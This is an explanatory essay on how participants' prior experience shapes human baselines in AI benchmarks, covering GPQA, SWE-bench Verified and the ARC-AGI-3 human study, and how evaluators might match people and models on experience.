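# Prior experience in human baselines for AI evaluations

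## What a human baseline is and what participants bring to it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the tasks given to an AI system. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of chemistry problems, while members of the public with no chemistry training score 35%, practising chemists score 55%, and specialists in the relevant branch of chemistry score 75%. One newspaper could accurately report that AI does far better than people, another that it does slightly better than professionals, and a third that it does much worse than experts. Evaluators sometimes divide the model's score by the human score to get a human-normalised score, which here is 171%, 109% or 80%, depending on the group.

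Whether a model outscores humans on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, can depend on who the participants are. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 88 of the questions to people recruited online. Individually, they answered 38% correctly, and their majority answers were right 44% of the time. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 68% on the same questions. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) put the average for experts in the relevant fields at about 70%. The two human figures come from different studies whose questions do not fully overlap, so the two-point gap between GPT-5-mini and the experts means little, but the much larger gap between lay people and experts is harder to attribute to the choice of questions.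 Romero and colleagues also report 85 to 88% for the leading models of the time, which is above both groups, so testing either group would give the same headline result for those models.

### Benchmarks and their raw scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The score is evidence about reasoning only to the extent that such problems represent it.

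GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are reasoning benchmarks, in which the model receives a question or puzzle and returns an answer. In an agentic benchmark, the model has to act, usually over many steps, in an environment such as a computer system or a game. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government-backed evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools (such as a web browser or a program that runs code), works in a loop, and decides for itself how to accomplish a task. The software that gives the model those tools, along with memory and a way to act, is called its harness, or scaffold.

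SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). For each problem, the model gets the original bug report and the project's code as it stood before a human programmer fixed the bug. The model must then change the code without seeing the tests that decide the result. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others check that whatever worked before still works. A person attempting the same problem needs to know Python, find their way around a large body of other people's code, and get a set of programming tools running. Multiple-choice questions require much less of this, which is one reason why participants' backgrounds raise different problems in the two kinds of benchmark.

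Raw scores are hard to read on their own. The Network's guide recommends human or other baselines partly for this reason, since a score of 10% may be strong or poor depending on how hard the tasks are. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, supply a good case. They wrote 405 questions that require a forecast of the outcome of a recent experiment in physics, chemistry or biology. The models they tested got between 14% and 26% right, which looks like plain failure until one learns that scientists working on questions from their own subfields got about 20%. (The comparison does not rescue the models as laboratory advisers. Sehwag and colleagues consider accuracy at this level far too low to guide experiments.)

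Benchmarks often lack a human baseline. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found no human baseline in 52, and more than a quarter of the 101 gave a human score without the number of people it was based on.

### Whom a baseline stands for

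A baseliner is a person who attempts evaluation tasks so that evaluators can compare an AI system with people. Baseliners are nearly always few, and they stand in for a much larger reference population, which is the group the evaluators want the baseline to represent, such as all adults or all practising virologists. In the chemistry example, the 35% might come from forty people who signed up on a website, but a headline about "people" would apply it to several billion.

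Researchers disagree about which population to choose, mostly because they want to know different things. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, is a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with the whole range of human cognition. They want the sample to reflect the breadth of the human population, but also to include abilities that people usually develop only through schooling. Romero and colleagues want a baseline for the whole world's population. Since nobody can test such a sample, they use language models to estimate how everyone else would have done, based on existing test results and the test takers' demographics. They object that evaluators tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators and online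 crowdworkers.

Other evaluators have narrower questions, which call for different participants. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agentic biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, has a baseline from biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games, tested members of the general public, according to *VISTA* (2026). A biosecurity official could learn very little from a random sample of adults about whether a model matches a trained biologist, and a panel of biologists would be an odd standard for games that are supposed to need no training.

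### Five kinds of prior experience

Naming a population does not specify what its members know that is relevant to the test. Words like "expert" and "novice" combine several kinds of experience, and a person can have a lot of one kind and none of another.

Domain expertise is general knowledge and skill in the field a task comes from, but it can be hard to decide which field that is. For example, an English teacher asked to judge whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several could reasonably call herself an expert in the English language without ever having studied linguistics. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) found that crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5% on such sentences, while those who claimed none scored 69.0%. Local students with a background in linguistics scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The paper suggests that the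 recruitment platform's description of "English language" expertise probably did not convey what linguistics is. Self-reported expertise is therefore weak evidence of domain expertise.

Task familiarity is practice with the format or type of task, apart from knowledge of its field. A woman with no degree who has solved logic puzzles every evening for twenty years could well beat a mathematics lecturer on a benchmark of logic puzzles, yet a recruiter who sorts applicants by qualifications would class her as a novice. Such skill begins to build quickly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who worked through a series of logic puzzles without AI help did substantially better in the last phase than in the first, and this improvement is very unlikely to have come from learning a new academic field.

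Psychologists have measured the effect for decades because it is also a problem for ordinary ability tests. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) summarise the research in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. Explaining to people how a test works has a negligible effect on their scores. Practice on sample questions raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and formal coaching by 0.33 to 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.40 standard deviations moves an average candidate above about 65% of people who have not practised. The gains are limited to the narrow ability that the person practised and do not seem to spread to broader ones, so the puzzle enthusiast's score is weak evidence of how she would do on other kinds of reasoning.

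Context is knowledge of the particular project, codebase or organisation a task comes from. A senior engineer with fifteen years of Python experience may have none of it when she is new to Django, the web framework that supplies nearly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. She has the domain expertise and knows the tools, but she doesn't know where things are in the code, why an odd-looking function exists, or which conventions the maintainers insist on. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the benchmark's annotators estimated that 39% of the repairs would take under fifteen minutes for an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase. The paper also reports that METR, an evaluation group whose "time horizon" measure of AI capability depends on human working times, had engineers carry out four of these quick repairs, which took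 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Missing context is an obvious possible explanation for the longer times, but nobody reported how well those engineers knew the projects, and Brand and Denain point out that four repairs are too few to settle anything.

Recruiters can easily overlook familiarity with the tools or the interface because they tend to assume that it comes with the job. A veteran security analyst, for example, might enter a hacking contest that allows AI assistants without ever having used one. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers such a contest, a "capture the flag" in which competitors solve security challenges. Among participants who rated their contest expertise as low but their AI expertise as high, 64% reached intermediate to high scores. Among those with little of either, 85% completed at most one challenge. Only three people resembled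 the veteran, with at least intermediate contest expertise and little skill with AI, and two of them also completed at most one challenge. Three people are too few to support conclusions about veterans, but the larger groups suggest that skill with a permitted tool can partly make up for a lack of education in the field. However, participants rated their own expertise, so these groupings may be inaccurate.

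The remaining kind of prior experience is earlier exposure to the test items. Suppose the evaluators of a coding benchmark recruit a Django maintainer, and one of the problems is a bug she fixed five years ago. She has domain expertise, context and exposure, so her success on that problem would not show how much each contributed. Testing her on a different Django bug would help separate them, because she could still use her context but not her memory of the old fix.

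Sommer and Arendasy report that people who take an ability test twice gain an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the second test repeats the same questions, and 0.22 to 0.23 when it uses different ones. This suggests that roughly speaking, more than half of the gain comes from familiarity with the type of task and the rest from having seen the particular questions. The split is not clean, because when the new questions differ only on the surface, such as in names or numbers, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions. A baseline participant who has seen close copies of the test items therefore often has almost the same advantage as one who has seen the items themselves.

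The ideal baseliner may be someone who has practised. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, a meta-analysis, cites three possible reasons why people improve when they retake a test. Their underlying ability may have grown, or they may have learned skills and strategies that work only on that test. Something irrelevant, such as nerves or a confusing layout, may also have stopped affecting their performance, in which case the later score is the better measurement. The size of the improvement does not show which of these happened.

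### Counterparts in AI systems

Each kind of experience has a rough counterpart in the way developers build an AI system or the way evaluators test it.

| Kind of experience | A person who has it | Closest counterpart in an AI system | A change that would remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | A virologist who answers questions on virology | Pretraining text: the books, papers and web pages on which developers first train a model | Questions from another field |
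| Task familiarity | A puzzle hobbyist with no degree | Reinforcement learning on similar environments: many attempts at one type of task, with a reward for success | A new format that needs the same knowledge |
| Context | A long-standing maintainer of a codebase | Material in the prompt, such as code, documents or notes on the project | A project that the test-taker has never seen |
| Familiarity with tools or interface | An analyst who uses the permitted software daily | The harness, and training in the use of its tools | A different set of tools |
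| Earlier exposure to test items | A student who has already seen the exam paper | Leaked test items in the training data | Fresh, unpublished items |

These counterparts can change a model's score substantially. The clearest evidence for the effect of task familiarity comes from Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They compared a base model for mathematics with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. On previously reported scores, the further-trained versions led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on the benchmark's own questions with reinforcement learning. They supplied one correct answer to teach the format, then rewarded each model when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the lead almost disappeared, although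 one family of models, trained to imitate a stronger system, stayed ahead. They conclude that much of the original lead came from practice with the task rather than better reasoning.

Material in the prompt had a smaller effect in *SciPredict*. Sehwag and colleagues ran their questions with and without background facts chosen by experts, and the facts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average. The facts came largely from earlier published studies, so they are closer to a specialist's reading than to an insider's knowledge of one laboratory. A model that lacks the private history of a codebase might therefore gain more or less than 3 points from being given it. Most models did better when the prompt included facts they could already supply if asked, which suggests that material in the prompt works partly as a reminder for models.

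The harness can matter as much as the model. Brand and Denain cite a score of 33% on SWE-bench Verified for one version of DeepSeek R1 with their own tools, and 57.6% with the harness its developer used. Some models in their tests failed at problems because they could not operate the tools. The interface may also change the task. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes experiments with grid puzzles that people see as coloured squares and models usually receive as arrays of digits, one digit for each colour. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, a model based its rule on numerical properties of the digits, which a person looking at the colours could not have found.

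OpenAI reported in February 2026 that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. One of its own models, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report did not call for, and the model's written reasoning drew on information about Django's release notes, where that parameter appears. Like the maintainer's memory of her own repair, this knowledge could be described either as a leaked answer or as context that any long-time Django user would have. More generally, pretraining makes the rows of the table hard to separate, because the same public web pages hold the textbooks, the codebases and often the test items.

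### Time, affordances and motivation

Two groups with identical experience can still produce different baselines if their affordances differ. Affordances are the tools, information, time and help that a test's rules allow. Evaluators recruit participants for their experience, but they set the affordances themselves and can change them for the same participants.

Kang and colleagues had participants answer questions about images under four sets of conditions. An image stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant liked, and the question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% when participants had a brief glimpse and no advance question to 81.0% when they had unlimited time and knew the question beforehand. On one of the ten source benchmarks, the range was 24 points. Every participant worked under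 all four conditions, so differences in experience between people cannot explain these gaps. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat participants under the hardest conditions and 6 beat them under the easiest. A report that described the participants only as ordinary adults could have given either 66.9% or 81.0% as the human baseline.

The same study suggests that human scores also depend on the tools participants have. For V\*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%. The participants in *HumanVQA* scored 61% at best, even though they had only two answers to choose from. The comparison is approximate because the samples of questions differ, but Kang and colleagues suspect that the targets were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size, in which case experience with pictures would not have helped. They recommend that evaluators let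 people zoom in on such images.

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. They admit that this gets harder as models come with tools built in. They compare crediting a model with whatever its harness makes possible to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires only that developers disclose any important differences between the AI and human tests.

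Motivation is harder to observe than any of this. In the pronoun study, the students beat the crowdworkers by about twelve points. The natural explanation is that the students knew more linguistics, though they could also have paid more attention. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* acknowledges that crowdsourcing risks inattentive answers, and people who click through sentences for a small fee may score 69% whatever they know. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Attention checks during the test would help, as would paying participants for correct answers.

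The *ABC-Bench* baseline involved many of these decisions. Its biologists needed at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python, and the organisers checked their résumés. They had at most five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The organisers banned AI assistance and enforced the ban with screenshots and by comparing submissions with AI models' answers. Only the biology and Python requirements concern experience, but the same biologists might well have set a different expert baseline with a ten-hour limit, a bonus for correct work or permission to use an AI assistant.

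## Whether a person and a model can be matched on experience

The argument for matching people and AI systems on experience is that a test score reflects both ability and preparation, whereas calling a system "human-level" is a claim about its ability. A difference in preparation can create a gap in scores where abilities are equal, or hide a gap where they are not. On this view, evaluators must either equalise preparation or estimate its effect on scores and adjust for it.

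Whether evaluators can match a person and a model on experience depends on what they mean by matching. They might try to give both the same life history, give both the same information during the test, choose a task that is new to both, or compare the model with the people whose work it would do.

Scores reflect preparation. Practice raises people's scores on ability tests, and Wang and Heckel found that it can account for most of one model's lead over another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes an extreme case, a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a suitable move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could play any video game well, but it could not play a game its examples did not cover. Chollet concludes that developers can "buy" skill with data or by building in their own knowledge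 of the task, and that such skill is not evidence of intelligence.

Chollet's real-life example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions in 2019. He points out that players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Only a few players managed this. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, report that it won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public, although one team beat it ten times in a row.

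### Claims about usefulness

The premise that the claim is about ability is weaker. Imagine a hospital choosing between a radiologist and software to read its X-rays. The hospital wants to know which would read next month's X-rays more accurately, and at what cost. The radiologist has trained for over a decade, and that training is part of what the hospital would be paying for, so it has no reason to discount the training to measure her raw talent. It has just as little reason to penalise the software for having learned from more images than she will ever see.

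For this kind of claim, the right comparison group is the people whose work the system would do, with the training, tools and preparatory study they normally have. Canaan and colleagues observe that in contests between humans, knowing more about the game or handling stress better counts as skill, while the same advantages can seem unfair in a machine. They add that an advantage that looks unfair in a game, such as access to huge amounts of information, may be what a practical problem requires. Burnell and colleagues, whose proposal is about cognitive abilities, also say that tests of those abilities cannot replace tests on the actual work a system will do.

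More generally, Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that which differences matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Needing electricity, for example, is no reason to mark an AI system down. But even the hospital has some interest in ability. If it buys a new type of scanner, the radiologist might adapt in a week, while the software might need retraining. A comparison on last year's X-rays would not have shown that difference.

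### Equal life histories

When the claim is about ability, the most literal way to equalise preparation would be to give the person and the model the same past experience. For a game, according to Canaan and colleagues, both players would need the same amount of practice at that game and similar ones, and the same access to knowledge compiled by others, such as books of chess openings. They would also need the same common sense, including knowing that dragons are usually dangerous and coins are usually worth collecting. The paper concludes that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a full history of human experiences, could compete on completely fair terms. Such a system would be so similar to a person that there would be little left to compare.

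*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how psychologists tried to roughly match a chimpanzee's experience to a child's. The chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, grew up with human parents and human children, and his teachers used American Sign Language in case only the shape of his vocal tract kept him from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar. Because his upbringing ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations, his failure was much better evidence about chimpanzees than a zoo chimpanzee's lack of language would be. Rough matching can therefore be informative, but a language model can't be raised in a family as Nim was.

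Evaluators might at least count experience. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from more than 160,000 recorded human games and then from over 100 million games against itself. Buckner estimates that Lee could not have played more than 50,000 games in his life, so by this count AlphaGo had at least 2,000 times as much practice.

Buckner thinks such counts tend to favor people by understating their experience. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds by a human standard while exaggerating how well humans meet it. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve separate images per second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes could get 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain appears to replay experiences many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than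 the single example most people would assume.

Buckner treats "one-shot" learning in the same way. People can recognise and draw an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once, and critics of neural networks objected that networks did this only after extensive training on other material. He replies that the people had also practised, by reading and writing for years before they came to the laboratory.

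This accounting is open to dispute. If replay during sleep counts as experience for a child, then every repeated pass over the same data should count for a network. Counting separate views also does little to close the gap in Go, because each of AlphaGo's games contained many positions. Buckner admits that it is hard to decide which features of human learning to count. But he is right that "people learn from fewer examples" means little until someone says what an example is, and that the common-sense answer favours people.

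Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty, and they mostly deal with it by controlling for experience. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), they interpret an animal's result in light of its evolutionary and individual history, its earlier training and its familiarity with the apparatus, and then try to rule out other ways it could have solved the task.

### Equal information at test time

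Evaluators have much more control over what happens during the test. Firestone argues for using that control by distinguishing competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their clumsiness hides what they know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the similar example of a model that cannot answer a question in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

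Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on people, and giving each a version of the task that suits it. One of his experiments took the second approach. Image-recognition programs, which had to pick from a fixed list of labels, had confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This seemed to show that they did not see as people do. But when people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

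Andrew Lampinen applied similar reasoning to language models and grammar. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which "holds" has to agree with "man". The models were almost perfect on shorter sentences of this type, but when a phrase like "near the cabinet" came between the noun and its verb, they fell below chance and people generally did better. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, relay Lampinen's objection that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

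Lampinen therefore put a few example sentences in the prompt. According to Lappin's (2026) summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, after two examples the smaller of two Chinchilla models did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost every type of sentence. Both models improved with eight examples. The two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions given to people. Lakretz and colleagues had used older models, so the difference between the two studies is not purely an effect of the prompt. The improvement from two examples to eight is cleaner evidence of the prompt's effect, because the models stayed the same.

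Testing models under the same conditions as people does not help every model. In another study of grammar, the models had answered an open question, whereas people had pressed one of two keys. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) repeated the test but gave the models the exact prompt that people had seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then outperformed the human participants, but two older models still did little better than guessing.

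*Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a test of Irish grammar, treats examples in the prompt as an unfair advantage for the model. Its human participants received no examples, and when the models had none either, people beat every model on all eleven grammatical phenomena. This is compatible with Lampinen's seemingly opposite view, because the participants in that earlier study had been through training, and in both cases the prompt should contain what the people received.

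A bare prompt may still put a model at a disadvantage, because it may not make clear what kind of response the evaluators want. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) tried to put people in a comparable position. Each participant answered only one test question, and all the screening questions came afterwards so that they could not serve as practice. The paper calls this "perhaps even contrived", since psychologists often let participants try a few practice items first.

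A person and a model given the same information may not be able to use it equally well. Lappin attributes much of the models' success with grammar to their near-perfect access to everything in the prompt, whereas people struggle to hold a long sentence in memory. A model may therefore outperform people on a deeply nested sentence because of better memory rather than a better grasp of grammar. Whether that counts as greater ability depends on what the evaluators set out to measure.

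Researchers also risk excusing every failure by a model. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?", but with the letters of the alphabet in a new order. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, people did about as well as on the ordinary version, while the models did substantially worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf accept that this could explain the gap. A sceptic could answer that people had to count too, and that almost any failure can be blamed on some incidental demand of the task. The best response is to give the model a tool that counts and see whether the gap closes.

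Some gaps between people and models remain after this treatment. Firestone describes an older type of image-recognition network that could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million. The images were simple, both sides chose between the same two answers, and poor eyesight could not explain the network's failure. He concludes that the difference was real for networks of that type.

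Evaluators can also equalise recent practice. Firestone cites networks that identified objects by texture and so labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After researchers retrained them on pictures in which texture was useless, they began to identify objects by shape, as people do. Wang and Heckel found that when every model was trained on a benchmark before the test, the models' rankings on two related sets of maths problems became more consistent. The human equivalent would be a practice session, but nobody knows how many hours of human practice correspond to a given amount of training. Letting people practise and training models until their scores stop rising would avoid the need to convert between the two, though it could take a long time and cost a lot in participants' fees.

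### Tasks that are new to both sides

Evaluators can choose a task for which neither the person nor the model has prepared, instead of trying to equalise their preparation. Chollet's account of intelligence explains why this might work. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to new situations. Priors are what a system knows before it starts to learn, such as rules written by a programmer or assumptions that evolution built into the brain. By this definition, if two systems start with similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

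The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During a training phase, the learner meets situations from a task, receives feedback and generates a "skill program" for that task. In the evaluation phase, the skill program faces new situations without the learner. A program that only plays chess is a skill program, and on this view its victories are evidence about the intelligence of whoever or whatever created it. That is why Chollet wants the tasks to be new to a system's developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, but only because its programmer had worked out how to solve them and written the method into the code.

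Chollet also wants tests to assume only the knowledge he believes people are born with, which covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. This excludes language, arrows, pictures of cats and games like chess. His ARC puzzles follow these rules, and so do the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

A similarly titled dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. Mitchell notes that psychologists still disagree about whether the knowledge in question is innate or learned in childhood, and the rules of the test depend on that distinction. Chollet's definition also relies on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that could produce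 it. Nobody can write out a person's memories as a program, so the definition can guide the design of a test but cannot be used to score a baseliner.

A more practical objection is that even a brand-new task may feel familiar to people. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this familiarity helps. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids enemies and spikes to fetch a key and reach a door. They then made versions with the same layout and goal but without some of the cues people rely on. For each version they recruited 120 new players online, told them nothing about the goal, and paid them $1 for finishing within 30 minutes.

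| Version of the game in Dubey and colleagues | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (for example, enemies look like coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
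| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

So many players gave up on the last version that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment to $2.25 to encourage people to finish. Because of the dropouts, the 20-minute figure probably understates how hard it was. The changes might also have made the game harder to see, regardless of what a player knew. To check this, the researchers tested a program that learned by trial and error on a smaller version of the game. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised empty space made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. This was probably because its neural network had a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike, which is a prior even though the program supposedly started from nothing.

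A first-time player already knows what keys, doors and ladders are. People took more than twice as long on the version with plain blocks as on the original. By Chollet's rules, the version with plain blocks would be a fairer test, because people have to learn what a picture of a key means.

But familiarity with pictures explains only a small part of the human advantage over that kind of program. In an even simpler game, players needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and about 6,500 with uninformative ones, while the learning program needed around 4 million in both cases. The human advantage shrank from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The remaining advantage could come from knowledge that the new graphics left intact, such as how gravity and arrow keys work, or from faster learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

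Prior knowledge can also lower people's scores. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. The 30 people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for experience just by subtracting points from the human score.

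### Two experienced players and a new game

Suppose a studio has made a game that nobody outside the company has seen. A thirty-year-old woman who has played about 200 games since childhood finishes it in 400 actions on her first attempt. A model trained on 10,000 similar games, for 20 hours each, takes 500 actions on its first attempt.

How much more experience the model has than she does depends on what we count. The model has practised on fifty times as many games, which suggests that she is much the better learner. If we count images instead, at ten per second, the two are almost equally experienced. The model has seen about 7.2 billion, and she has seen about 6.3 billion if she is awake for sixteen hours a day. Neither unit is obviously right, because most of what she has seen has nothing to do with games, but some of it helps her play them, such as seeing keys open doors.

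The studio can easily give both players the same screen and controls and no instructions. Then she can't have won because someone told her the goal, but she might still have won because she recognised the door. The game also isn't entirely new to either player. Its designers borrowed conventions from the games she grew up with, and the model's developers may have chosen the 10,000 training games because they expected a test like this one.

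It would be more informative to change the game and see how each result changes. Say the studio replaces the pictures with plain blocks, and she now needs 1,000 actions while the model needs 550. Her original lead probably depended on the pictures. Next, the studio restores the pictures but reverses a rule that nearly all such games share, so players must touch enemies instead of avoiding them. If she needs 700 actions and the model needs 6,000, the model's first result relied heavily on conventions it had learned in training. The studio still hasn't matched the two histories, but it has learned which parts of them the scores depended on.

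Until someone runs those variations, the scores of 400 and 500 support only the claim that the model does nearly as well as an experienced adult on a new game of a familiar kind. That may be all the studio needs. If it wants help finding faults in its next release, it should compare the model with its professional testers and can treat the 10,000 training games as a point in the model's favour.

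## People who have never seen the task

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, has run a large-scale experiment much like the one at the imaginary studio. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games. The benchmark scores AI systems by how many actions they need compared with people who are also playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report, describes the games and the study of human players on which the scores are based.

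Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the goal, so players have to work it out by trying things. In one game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player has to take a symbol across a map to another object, transforming the symbol on the way to match. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to work as a tutorial.

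The designers followed Chollet's rules about prior knowledge, so the games have no familiar pictures like the keys and ladders in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers did assume that players have a feel for gravity and bouncing. The games also have to differ from existing video games and from one another. As a practical check, the designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

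These rules can't remove familiarity with the type of task. A lifelong gamer still knows that the first level usually introduces the controls and that later levels tend to combine skills from earlier ones.

### The human study

The ARC Prize Foundation counts only a person's first attempt at a game, because later attempts would partly measure memory. With practice, persistent players in the 2025 preview got down to the theoretical minimum number of moves in the three games then available. More than 1,200 people played online, but the foundation did not use their results for scoring because some of them might have played anonymously before logging in. It tested people in person instead.

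The 90-minute sessions took place at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation's documents differ slightly on how many people took part and what they were paid. The technical report counts 486 participants, who received $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a post published with the data, reports 458 participants and a base payment of about $130, with the same bonus. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports about 500 participants and a payment of $115.

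Participants played about nine games per session. Staff prompted them to stop a game after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. They could restart their current level but could not replay a finished one or try the same game twice. The researchers discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort, and they counted a game as attempted only if the participant took more than 30 actions in it.

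According to ARC Prize, people and models received the same information. Both got the same short prompt and a list of the available actions, and neither was told that the games belonged to an ARC test. The prompt in the technical report begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." However, people saw coloured pictures, while the models in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) received each grid as text.

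The foundation doubts that this difference holds models back. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when Duke University researchers built software around it, although the input format stayed the same. This is good evidence that the format wasn't holding the model back on that game, but the model scored 0% on another game with and without the software. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, rather than planning, limits agents on these games.

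Participants also gained experience during the session. By her ninth game, a participant who had never played anything of the kind would know that there was always a hidden goal, that the first level was a lesson and that she could safely experiment, even though that particular game was new to her.

Some critics object that people who sign up for such sessions may be keener on puzzles than the average adult. ARC Prize replies that it did not select anyone for puzzle-solving experience or ability. In its post on the human data, it also says that participants varied in age, education, income and line of work, and that nobody mentioned AI testing to them. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the foundation picked strong solvers, but strong solvers may still have been more likely to come. A sample of people who could spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco is also a weak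 basis for claims about people in general.

The payments may matter more than the recruitment. The benchmark measures how few moves players make, but the foundation paid participants $5 for solving a game, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key. Some restarted levels to finish them more efficiently, which suggests that they cared about efficiency anyway.

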